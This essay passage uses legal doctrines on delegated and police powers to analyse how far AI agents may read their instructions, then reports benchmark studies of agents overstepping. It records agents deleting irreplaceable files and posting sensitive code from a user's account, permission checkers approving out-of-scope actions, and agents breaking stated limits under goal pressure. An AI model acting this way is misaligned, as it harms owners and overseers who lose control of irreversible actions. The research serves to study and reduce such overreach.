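| Ensuring "safe and healthful working conditions" | Require vaccination or testing for 84 million workers |
| Setting the "best system of emission reduction" | Move the country's electricity generation away from coal |
| Power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules in an emergency | Cancel $430 billion of debt |

The Supreme Court rejected all three. Justice Gorsuch, who applied the 1964 Civil Rights Act as broadly as its words allowed in *Bostock*, is among the doctrine's strongest defenders. The two positions can be reconciled because the employer in *Bostock* was trying to escape a duty, whereas the agencies were claiming powers that belonged to Congress. A reader can consistently apply prohibitions as written and require express permission for large delegated powers.

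The doctrine's best-known illustration comes from the debt case, *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). Justice Barrett imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The children have fun, but Barrett thought most parents would think the trip went beyond their instruction. An ordinary listener understands that the card is for something like pizza or a film.

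She did not insist that the parent mention amusement parks. The trip would look more reasonable if the parent had left tickets on the kitchen counter, shown the babysitter where the suitcases were, or said that there was $2,000 to spend on entertainment. It would also look more reasonable if the babysitter were a grandparent or had taken the children on such trips before. An AI agent could use similar evidence. If the owner of the invoice assistant creates a separate bank account, puts £2,000 in it and connects it to the assistant, that is evidence that she wants the assistant to make payments, even if she hasn't rewritten her instruction.

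Kagan (2023), in *Biden v. Nebraska*, rejected the whole approach. Congress had enacted the student-loan law about 20 years earlier so that the Secretary of Education could help borrowers in national emergencies. She thought its broad language meant what it appeared to mean, and that the majority was overriding a choice Congress had made. In an earlier dissent, she had explained that legislators delegate broadly because they know they often lack the expertise to regulate well, and because they can't easily anticipate how circumstances will change. A judge who requires them to name each major power in advance deprives them of the benefit of delegating.

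This is a serious objection to the conservative reading of any instruction. People often choose a phrase such as "deal with" because they can't list everything that might come up. But someone who wants an agent to handle unforeseen problems has not necessarily authorized it to use unforeseen powers. The invoice assistant's owner expected bills she had not seen before, but she did not expect her assistant to acquire a bank login. Kagan's argument is more persuasive when the author knew roughly what the agent could do and trusted it to respond to new events.

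### Can a power to regulate imports include a tax?

The doctrine came before the U.S. Supreme Court again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" importation in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Six of the nine justices held that the law did not authorise the tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

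Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They argued that Congress would not give away its power to tax through vague language. Whenever Congress had let a President set tariffs before, it had said so explicitly and usually capped the rate or duration, or required an investigation first. No President had used the 1977 law for tariffs in almost half a century, though several had used it for other purposes.

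Past non-use is good evidence when a President had the option all along, but not when an assistant previously had no way to make payments.

Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. She noted that the law combines nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with 11 kinds of transaction, which makes 99 powers. If "regulate importation" included tariffs, it would be the only one of the 99 that had anything to do with raising revenue. She repeated her objection to requiring special clarity from Congress and wrote that she didn't need that requirement here, because the government's case failed under ordinary interpretation.

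The government also argued that a President who may ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority replied that a tax is a different kind of act, since it takes money from American importers. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI agent. Permission to refuse a supplier's offer doesn't give the invoice assistant permission to accept it with a 10% discount, because accepting commits the company to spending money.

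The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, which the vote only partly supports. The three dissenters, led by Kavanaugh, accepted the doctrine in principle, but thought that the 1977 law was clear enough and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway. Six justices therefore still endorse some version of it, but they disagreed on whether it applied to one of the largest assertions of presidential power in years.

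Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about what the doctrine is. Barrett treats it as part of working out what words most naturally mean in context, while Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule that protects the principal. He reads the babysitter story as a case about agency. If one parent leaves the children with the other, the same words might well permit a trip to the amusement park, but the babysitter has less freedom because she is exercising someone else's authority. He cites English and American decisions since the eighteenth century, including an 1841 ruling that a mine's manager could not borrow on the owners' credit without express authority, even in an emergency.

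Gorsuch gives another reason for strictness that applies less well to software. Congress may be unable to take back a power it has given, because the President can veto the bill and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber. A private principal can withdraw an agent's authority, as the owner of the invoice assistant can by disconnecting it from the bank. For her, the case for an express-permission rule is therefore strongest for acts she can't undo, such as signing a contract.

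### Rollercoasters and a live alligator

Barrett's argument depends partly on how ordinary people understand instructions, which Tobia and colleagues tested. They asked 475 American adults to imagine a parent who hires a babysitter for two days, hands over a credit card and tells the babysitter to use it to make sure the children enjoy themselves. Each person read one of five endings, said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the babysitter's response was from 1 to 7. The researchers later repeated the study with 445 people.

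| What the babysitter did | Violated the instruction (first study) | Violated it (repeat) | Reasonableness (first study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch together | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and never used the credit card | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |
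| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

Few people agreed with Barrett that the amusement park went beyond the instruction. Most thought even the alligator followed the instruction, although they rated it the least reasonable response.

Defenders of the doctrine objected to the sample. Josh Blackman, a law professor, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that a road trip with a hotel would require express authorisation. His father told him that if a babysitter had taken the children to a Six Flags park without permission, they would probably have called the police. In the repeat study, though, only 7% of parents and 10% of people who had hired a babysitter thought the amusement park trip violated the instruction. These percentages rest on small numbers, since only about 170 of the 445 participants were parents, or roughly 34 for each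 ending.

Another objection was that the question asked about violation, and someone can think that a babysitter has not violated an instruction without thinking that the parent authorised the trip. When Tobia and colleagues asked about authorisation directly, 85% said that the instruction authorised it. When they asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it, 57% agreed. That is still a majority, but the 43% who did not agree are enough that a babysitter ought to call the parents first.

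Every version of the story also ended with the children having fun. People may judge the babysitter more kindly when they know that nothing went wrong and don't see the hotel bill. An AI agent has to choose before it knows the outcome.

The researchers tested another defence of the doctrine, which is that people find a text less clear when more depends on it. In their story, Bob wants to deposit money and believes that his bank is open on Saturday. Some participants read that little depended on whether he was right, while others read that an important cheque would bounce if he was wrong. The share who thought Bob's claim to know was true fell from 95% to 86% when the stakes were higher. But the higher stakes made no detectable difference to whether participants found the bank's written rule about opening hours clear.

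These results suggest that ordinary people don't automatically read an instruction as excluding a large new power, but they don't show that an agent should use that power. The robot in Lavaland kept its estimate of what Alice wanted separate from its caution about being wrong, and the invoice assistant can do the same. Most readers may well think "deal with" includes paying a bill, but the assistant may still have good reason to ask first because the money might not be recoverable.

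The gap between the last column of the table and the other two matters for the same reason. An agent that asks only whether it would violate an instruction will permit the alligator, while one that asks whether its principal would find the act a reasonable response will choose the pizza. Tobia and colleagues found that judgments about the instruction's purpose were more closely related to judgments of reasonableness than to those of violation, which followed its literal meaning more closely.

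An agent can also go wrong by doing too little. In the first study, almost half of the participants thought that the babysitter who played cards and left the credit card unused had violated the instruction, far more than objected to the amusement park. This is partly because the parent had told the babysitter to use the card, so leaving it unused broke the literal instruction. But the result suggests that an owner who connects a bank account and asks her assistant to pay bills will be unhappy if it just keeps drafting emails.

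### Appeal, amendment and time

Mr Justice Crane's literal reading of the embryo definition did little lasting harm because the Court of Appeal reversed it after nine weeks. If the invoice assistant misreads its instruction, no higher court reviews the decision, and the payment may be final before anyone knows the instruction's meaning was in doubt. The assistant also has no one to argue against its reading. The judges in *Quintavalle* had opposing lawyers and, by one critic's account, kilos of written evidence, and they may still have been wrong about what Parliament knew in 1990.

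Parliament could correct them too. Nineteen days after Crane's ruling, while the appeal was still pending, a new Act made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. In 2008 a UK Parliament research paper described a bill to revise and update the 1990 law, and the Act that followed removed the requirement of fertilisation from the definition of an embryo. Congress took longer to respond to *McBoyle*, adding aircraft to the law on stolen vehicles in 1945. A judge who reads a statute narrowly can therefore leave any correction to the legislature, which will at least hear about the problem because courts publish their decisions. The invoice assistant's owner could amend her instruction faster than any legislature could amend a statute, but the only sign of a problem she sees may be a line on a bank statement.

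Courts also have time to deliberate. ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003) records that the Lords heard the case on 19 and 20 February and gave their decision on 13 March, 16 months after the first ruling. An AI agent may settle a similar question in a few seconds, between opening an invoice and paying it, but it doesn't always have to. If a supplier gives the company 30 days to pay, the agent has most of a month to get an answer from its owner.

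## Police powers after the police gained new sensors

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. Neither its words nor a police officer's basic authority has changed since then. An officer may look at whatever is open to public view but usually needs a warrant to search a home. The officials in the major questions cases wanted an old law to support a new kind of act, whereas police officers with new equipment usually say they are still just looking.

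The rule that police may look at whatever is in public view is older than the Fourth Amendment. An English court declared in 1765 that the eye cannot commit a trespass, and American judges later added that officers needn't shield their eyes when they pass a house. The rule gave police only a modest power when an officer could see just what any passer-by could, for as long as he was willing to stand there. Aircraft extended that power, and in 1986 the Supreme Court let police look into a fenced back garden from 1,000 feet without a warrant, because private flights had become routine.

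### Heat from a garage roof

Federal agent William Elliott suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon, under lamps that give off a lot of heat. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague scanned the building from a car with a thermal imager, which turns infrared radiation into a picture. The garage roof and one side wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a warrant based partly on the scan, and agents found more than 100 plants.

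In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the government argued that a thermal imager had measured only heat leaving the outside of the house. Justice Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court, replied that a powerful microphone likewise picks up only sound that has left the house. He held that the police conduct a search, and normally need a warrant, when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could previously have learned only by entering it. Police had been free to look at a home from the street, but its walls had kept the inside private. Scalia wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment took effect.

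Justice Stevens, dissenting with three others, thought that heat leaving a building enters the public domain, where a neighbour might notice it from snow melting faster on one part of the roof. The pictures were too crude to show any person or activity. Scalia agreed that the device was crude, but he wanted a rule that would also cover equipment then in development, including radar that could detect people through walls. When an update gives an AI agent a small power that will probably grow, its owner has a similar choice between a rule for the power as it is and one that also covers what it may become.

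The weak point in Scalia's rule is its exception for devices in general public use. Stevens called it "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy grows as such devices spread. The law professor Orin Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, notes that within a decade of the decision the public routinely used infrared thermometers that cost about $50. He thinks it is no longer entirely clear whether police need a warrant for thermal imaging.

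### Twenty-eight days behind a car

In 1983 the Supreme Court let police use a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads, since an officer driving behind it could have seen the same things. The defendant warned that this would allow round-the-clock tracking of anybody. The Court said it could consider such tracking if it ever occurred. A year later the Court required a warrant for monitoring a beeper inside a home.

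Police then attached a GPS device to Antoine Jones's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), prosecutors used his trips to a stash house to tie him to a drug conspiracy, and he received a life sentence. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but for different reasons. Scalia's majority opinion called it a search because the police had physically intruded on Jones's property to get information. The opinion left open whether electronic tracking without a trespass would also violate the Constitution.

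Justice Alito, writing for four justices, was more concerned with the 28 days of tracking. Before computers, he wrote, such surveillance would have required "a large team of agents, multiple vehicles, and perhaps aerial assistance", but GPS made it "relatively easy and cheap". Officers had always been free to follow a car on a public road, but the expense had usually kept them from doing so for long. Justice Sotomayor joined the majority but also agreed with Alito's objection to long-term monitoring, so five justices shared that objection.

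In a hypothetical case where a tail needs four officers at a time, following one person day and night for 28 days takes 4 × 24 × 28 = 2,688 officer-hours. If a GPS device takes eight hours to install and check, the same effort can track 336 people. A police chief with enough officers for only one or two such tails would save them for people she had strong reason to suspect. The labor that tailing required therefore made the police choose their targets carefully, which is part of what a warrant requirement does for searches of homes.

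### Following someone last month

A mobile phone company's records show roughly where each phone has been. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained such records about a suspect. According to the Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), *Carpenter* stressed that people carry their phones almost everywhere, including to doctors' offices and political headquarters. The records also covered everyone, not just people under investigation, and let the police look back in time.

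Reconstructing a person's past movements differs from the tracking in *Jones*. With enough money, police in 1980 could have followed a suspect for 28 days, but they could not have gone back and followed someone they had not suspected at the time. To learn where that person had been, they had to rely on witnesses and whatever papers the person had left behind.

The government also relied on an older rule that people lose protection for information they give to a company, such as the telephone numbers they dial. The Court refused to extend that rule to phone location records. The rule had been tolerable partly because the records it exposed revealed relatively little, and location records reveal far more than dialled numbers or bank records. People also don't really share their location records in the usual sense, because they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

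*Chatrie* began with a robbery in May 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to hand over data about every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied the data without names. The police narrowed the list, obtained two hours of movement data for the remaining phones, and then got the identities of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery.

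On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that acquiring Chatrie's location data was a search. Google's service was more precise than the records in *Carpenter*, placing a phone within about 20 metres, and it logged the phone's position an average of 720 times a day, compared with 101. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search, but the Court said that protection doesn't depend on how much information the police obtain. It also rejected the argument that Chatrie had volunteered his data by turning the service on, because Google had repeatedly prompted users to do so, often warning that their devices would not otherwise work correctly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy.

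The decision is easier to defend on the ground that the police had gained the ability to look up where people had been than on the ground of cost. Tailing a man for two hours was always cheap, so a judge who looked only at cost might have sided with the government. But nobody had a reason to tail Chatrie until after the robbery.

Police may still use a tool after a court rules that using it is a search, but they have to justify the use. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was reasonable.

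### Restoring the balance in both directions

Kerr calls this pattern equilibrium-adjustment. When a new technology or social practice greatly expands or reduces police power, judges tighten or loosen the rules to restore the earlier balance. He compares them to drivers who hold a steady speed through mountains by pressing the accelerator uphill and easing off downhill.

He illustrates the balance by imagining a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Criminals have to meet in person, and officers have to watch them, question witnesses or break down doors. Each later invention helps one side or both. The telephone let conspirators plan without being seen together, but it also let the police tap their calls.

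Cars are a case where the theory favours the police. Before cars, smugglers moved their goods slowly, often in open wagons. During Prohibition in the 1920s, they could lock whisky in the boot of an ordinary-looking car and drive away quickly. If cars had received the same protection as homes, officers would have needed a warrant to search one, and the car would usually have been gone before a judge signed the warrant. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that it contained evidence or illegal goods.

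Chief Justice Taft's opinion justified searching cars without warrants by comparing them to ships, which officials had traditionally searched that way. He gave another reason in private. Kerr quotes a 1923 letter in which Taft called the car the greatest instrument in many years for escaping punishment and complained that "we haven't as yet neutralized its effect". The letter is the best evidence that at least one judge consciously thought in terms of balance. The evidence that the Court restored the old balance is much weaker, because Kerr found no cases challenging searches of carriages and nobody knows exactly what limits applied to them.

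White-collar crime had a similar effect. In 1886 the Court treated an order to hand over business papers much like a forced entry into a home. But investigators of price-fixing or fraud often need documents before they can show probable cause, and in 1906 the Court allowed such orders under a far looser standard.

Courts don't treat every power this way. Railways and telephones tied the American economy together, and Kerr observes that judges took this as a reason for the balance between Congress and the states to change. Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce grew enormously as a result. The scope of an instruction can grow in the same way. If a company doubles its number of suppliers, the owner who told her assistant to deal with invoices presumably wants it to handle twice as many.

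### "May read anything in the shared drive"

A rule may permit an act without limiting how often or how widely the agent may do it, because cost or incapacity already keeps the act rare. In practice, the limit then consists of the rule's words plus that obstacle. Removing the obstacle without replacing it changes the rule, even though the text stays the same.

When a new sensor removes an obstacle, the change matters only if the obstacle was preventing something the rule's author would have wanted to prevent. In 1927 the Supreme Court let officers shine a searchlight on a boat's deck, where they found cases of illegal liquor. Darkness had hidden the liquor, but anyone nearby could have seen it in daylight, so the searchlight took away little privacy that the law had been protecting.

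The lesson also shows a gap in the conservative reading, which has the agent ask before taking an action that was impossible when the author wrote the instruction. Police could always follow a car for an hour, but following one for 672 hours was impractical. An agent that checks each action separately against its old abilities will find nothing new in such a series, so it has to check the total as well.

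Suppose a company told its assistant that it "may read anything in the shared drive" when the assistant could only open files that somebody named. The drive holds 80,000 files, and the assistant read about 2,000 of them in its first year. After an update, it can read the whole drive in an afternoon and connect what it finds. The company had left some sensitive files unrestricted because it didn't expect anyone to look through the whole drive. These include a salary spreadsheet in the wrong folder, some sick notes and nine years of calendars.

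A manager now asks which employees are likely to leave this year. The assistant could make a good guess from a forgotten CV, a run of unexplained appointments and a request for a reference. The instruction covers each of these files, and a patient enough person could have done the same work. But the staff had relied on nobody being that patient, just as drivers before GPS tracking relied on nobody having the patience to follow them everywhere.

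The assistant should still be willing to search. If someone has lost a contract, searching all 80,000 file names is the kind of help the permission was for, and it reveals little about anyone. But the assistant should ask before it compiles information about a particular person or reads the whole drive. Having to give a reason and get approval would replace the old obstacle, much as the warrant does for location data. Police officers don't sign their own warrants, and for the same reason the manager who wants the profile shouldn't be the one who approves it.

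Kerr's theory supports both widening and narrowing powers, but an agent should only narrow its own. In *Carroll*, it was judges who widened the officers' powers. If staff moved their contracts to a password-protected app, the assistant would lose access to files it needs, and someone at the company might reasonably widen its permission. The assistant shouldn't bypass the password on its own, even if the change had clearly upset the balance.

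### Which balance, and who restores it

Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, objects that the theory is really originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had at its adoption. Slobogin (2011) argues in *An Original Take on Originalism* that the theory can't explain the exception in *Kyllo* for devices in general public use. That exception lets police use binoculars and perhaps telescopes to see activities inside a home that no colonial officer could have seen.

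In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, Kerr replies that the baseline can be any time before the new technology arrived. In *Jones*, Scalia looked back to 1791, Alito to the time before computers and Sotomayor to the time before the digital age, yet all three tried to restore an earlier level of privacy. This answers the charge of originalism, but it leaves judges free to choose a baseline that suits them. Kerr concedes that his theory can support either side in a hard case, but says it frames the debate and that no theory could dictate every result.

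That may be enough for a theory about judges, but an agent needs a fixed baseline. If it compares each update only with the one before, ten small updates could take it from opening single files to profiling the staff without any step looking large. It should compare its current abilities with those it had when the owner wrote the instruction, or last reviewed it knowing what the agent could do.

Another objection is that the theory relies on how a very select group sees the balance. Blackman (2011) quotes this complaint from Scott Greenfield in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article*. Greenfield also thinks the balance should be between police and citizens, not police and criminals, because courts rarely hear about the law-abiding people whom police search.

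Kerr accepts that judges know little about the effects of their rules, and claims only that they *try* to restore the balance. The old rule at least gives them a reference point. Someone who was comfortable in a light jacket can tell that they need a heavier one when the temperature drops 15 degrees, without calculating heat loss. Judges can likewise tell which way to adjust, but not how far, and this doesn't settle Greenfield's question of whose view counts. A company can do better by counting how many files its assistant opened each week before and after the update. It should also consult the employees whose files these are, since they may never learn that the assistant has read them.

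Stevens raised the remaining objection in *Kyllo*, where he wanted to leave new surveillance technology to legislators. Kerr largely agrees about timing. He thinks courts should usually wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because legislatures can adapt more flexibly in the meantime and are less likely to act once a court has ruled. The Supreme Court left telephone calls unprotected in its first wiretapping case, in 1928, and took 39 years to change its position. Scalia rejected such caution in a 2010 case about text messages, calling changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

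Waiting is a problem because the police can keep using the device in the meantime. An AI agent can reverse that default by opening only the files people ask for, as it did before the update, until the company's owner decides.

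## Current AI agents given tasks with unstated limits

When asked to tidy up a folder of five files, Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all of them. Two were project files, two were obvious rubbish, and one was an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a company's live database. A careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 harmless tasks of this kind. They call a run overeager if the agent changes something or reads a sensitive location without explicit or implied authorisation from the request. Every task can be finished without overstepping. To check that a task tested caution, they scripted cautious, moderate and reckless ways of doing it, and kept the task only if the reckless script set off traps that the cautious one avoided.

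Across about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models, agents overstepped in 10.8% of runs on average. The software around the model mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before it continues. OpenHands finished at least as much work, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. Qu and colleagues switched off the permission checks that normally screen an agent's actions, so Claude Code's users would probably see a lower rate.

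Newer models also overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 documented incidents into 286 tasks, from travel bookings to legal paperwork. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions fall outside the user's authorisation. In one task, a user asks why a program won't compile and suggests consulting a forum. The agent finds the fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

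The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and software. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%). In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authorisation more often under ordinary pressures, such as a shortcut that saves several steps, than when malicious text was planted where they would encounter it (23.5% against 17.6%).

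These rates don't show how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks come from known failures. On the other hand, only the listed actions count against an agent, so it could overstep in some other way and still pass.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. If each run independently had a 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one violation, but only 24.3% did. The same agent therefore seems to make the same mistake whenever it gets the same task. Under a standing instruction, a mistake that nobody notices could keep recurring, but a single correction could prevent many later ones.

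### What a scope statement adds

Qu and colleagues ran 76 of their tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a short section stating the scope of the user's consent. All these runs used Claude Code, with three different models:

| Model | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
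| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Their explanation is that when the prompt lists what the agent may touch, the agent only has to compare each action with the list. Without the list, it has to work out the limits from the request and the folder's contents, as it usually must with real users. A benchmark that always stated the scope would have given Claude Code with GLM-4.6 a perfect score.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 17.1-point gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points when the wording style, the clutter in the folder and other features of the tasks were also varied. The 76 tasks were hand-picked, so the table shows what a scope statement can do in sensitive cases, not its average effect.

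*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) found a much larger effect with newer products. The study tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Each product has a permission checker, a separate model call that approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

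The agents proposed more out-of-scope actions as the requests became less specific. Codex never proposed one when the request named its target, but it did for 75% of the requests that gave a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my". The checkers approved most of the out-of-scope actions: 54% in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

Whether those approvals were mistakes is debatable. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for certain tickets, and the answer key permits deleting only that user's own files. A checker without access to this rule could hardly enforce it, but it could have detected that the request didn't say whose files to delete and blocked the action until someone specified.

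Stronger checkers didn't solve the problem. With a larger model, Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77. Claude Code's checker missed 1 of 24, down from 10, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage of checking, and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code's checker also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

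Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what was permitted, such as deleting only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to a particular component. On the same recorded actions, the three checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents started the 128 requests afresh with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Codex's share of correct final results rose from 34% to 99%, and Claude Code's from 25% to 94%.

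Some of the remaining misses came from confusing permission with risk. In one run, the Codex checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because they looked small or reversible. Reversibility is a good reason to act when the owner's wishes are unclear, but a poor one when she has just written down which files to leave alone.

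The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so each was complete and correct. They didn't test partial or outdated statements, such as an instruction written before the agent gained a new ability. The owner of the invoice assistant could not have written "pay only bills that match an order" when the assistant had no way to pay anything. The result is strong evidence for asking her to write such a sentence when the assistant gets the bank login, but it doesn't show how well her old instruction would work.

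### When the limit blocks the goal

In those reruns, the agent could finish the job without breaking any limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks where that was impossible. The 30 tasks simulate security tests that a company might commission on its own websites. In each one, the agent is told to recover a hidden code, but the only way to get it breaks a limit stated in the instructions, so the right response is to stop and report failure.

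The agents broke a rule in 558 of 1,440 runs (39%). In 227 of these, an automatic check found that the agent had submitted the code, which it could get only by breaking a rule. Another model read the remaining runs and found violations in 331 more. In 46 of those 331, the agent had obtained the code but didn't submit it.

Each model also attempted the tasks without limits, to measure its skill. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81.1% of these and respected the limits in 70.0% of the restricted runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1% but respected the limits in only 34.4%. Trinity Large Thinking respected the limits most often, in 86.7% of restricted runs, but solved only 12.2% of the unrestricted tasks. It may have respected the limits partly because it rarely got far enough in a task to break them, much as the weaker agents in the traffic experiment looked well behaved.

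The true adherence rates are probably somewhat higher. An expert reviewed 50 runs that the judging model had flagged and found that 14 were within scope. The tasks also put agents under as much pressure as possible, and Caldwell and colleagues treat their violation rates as an upper bound for jobs that have a legitimate solution. Rewriting the limits as a formal list of rules instead of a casual message made no significant difference overall.

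Together with Yang and colleagues' reruns, this suggests that a clear limit works well when it tells the agent which of several routes to take, and much less well when it tells the agent to give up. The agents and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the distinction matters for goals like "keep costs down". An assistant that has run out of permitted ways to save money is in the same position as the agents in these tests, and it may break a limit in its instructions even if it understands the limit, as can happen in reward hacking.

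### Questions that come too late

Agents in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents went out of bounds in 14.0% of the runs where they asked before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the others.

That gap may be larger than it looks, because many agents asked only after overstepping. Of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, 214 had no contact until after the first violation. If those runs are counted as not asking, the violation rate is about 5% for agents that asked in time and 25% for the rest. That calculation slightly overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps in its first minute has had no chance to ask. More cautious agents may also both ask more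 and overstep less. In addition, the simulated user always answered and was instructed to refuse anything out of bounds, which real people often fail to do.

Agents also fail by asking needless questions, though this appears to be a minor problem. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 complaints about how agents handled delegated work, which they sorted into 23 categories. Of these complaints, 7.5% were about agents acting outside the task, 4.2% about agents taking a consequential step without asking, and 1.2% about agents asking when they should have proceeded.

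These figures are shares of complaints, and few people bother to post about an unnecessary question. Mittal and colleagues therefore also asked 73 experienced users to rate short descriptions of failures, with 14 to 17 people rating each category. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the severity of needless questions at 1.93 and of bypassing a security control at 4.24. They also rated acting without asking as both serious and hard to notice. This supports the earlier assumption that an unwanted payment is far worse for the owner than a question, at least while questions are rare.

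An agent can ask fewer questions if people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant that took 18 actions over the same simulated day. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

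One group of participants approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
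|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| An AI reviewer, then the participant | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of what came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval. (The difference from the AI reviewer's group was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.)

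Approving an action isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who approves a lounge pass may want one, and everyone in the third group who was asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight said yes. But all three groups saw the same actions, so the appeal of those actions can't easily explain why one group approved so many more. Perhaps people assumed that any action their own rules let through to them must be reasonable. Yan's experiment can't confirm this, because the three designs differed in several ways and later recruits all went into the third group.

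A rule such as "ask before spending money" is a sensible stopgap when the invoice assistant gains a new ability, but the owner must then decide on every payment, even when she is busy. It would help her more to decide some cases permanently, with a rule such as "pay bills that match an order, up to £500, and never sign a contract".

### Prompts written for earlier models

An instruction's effect can also change when a new model interprets it, even if the agent's tools stay the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models "can sometimes now produce unexpected results". Earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas Opus 4.7 followed them literally. Anthropic advised users to adjust their prompts.

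Suppose a lawyer's old model always stopped after finding three problems in a contract. She wanted about ten, so she wrote "list every possible problem". A newer model that follows this instruction exactly lists 90, including the choice of font. Her instruction relied on the agent doing less than she asked, which is an assumption about its ability to interpret instructions rather than its ability to act.

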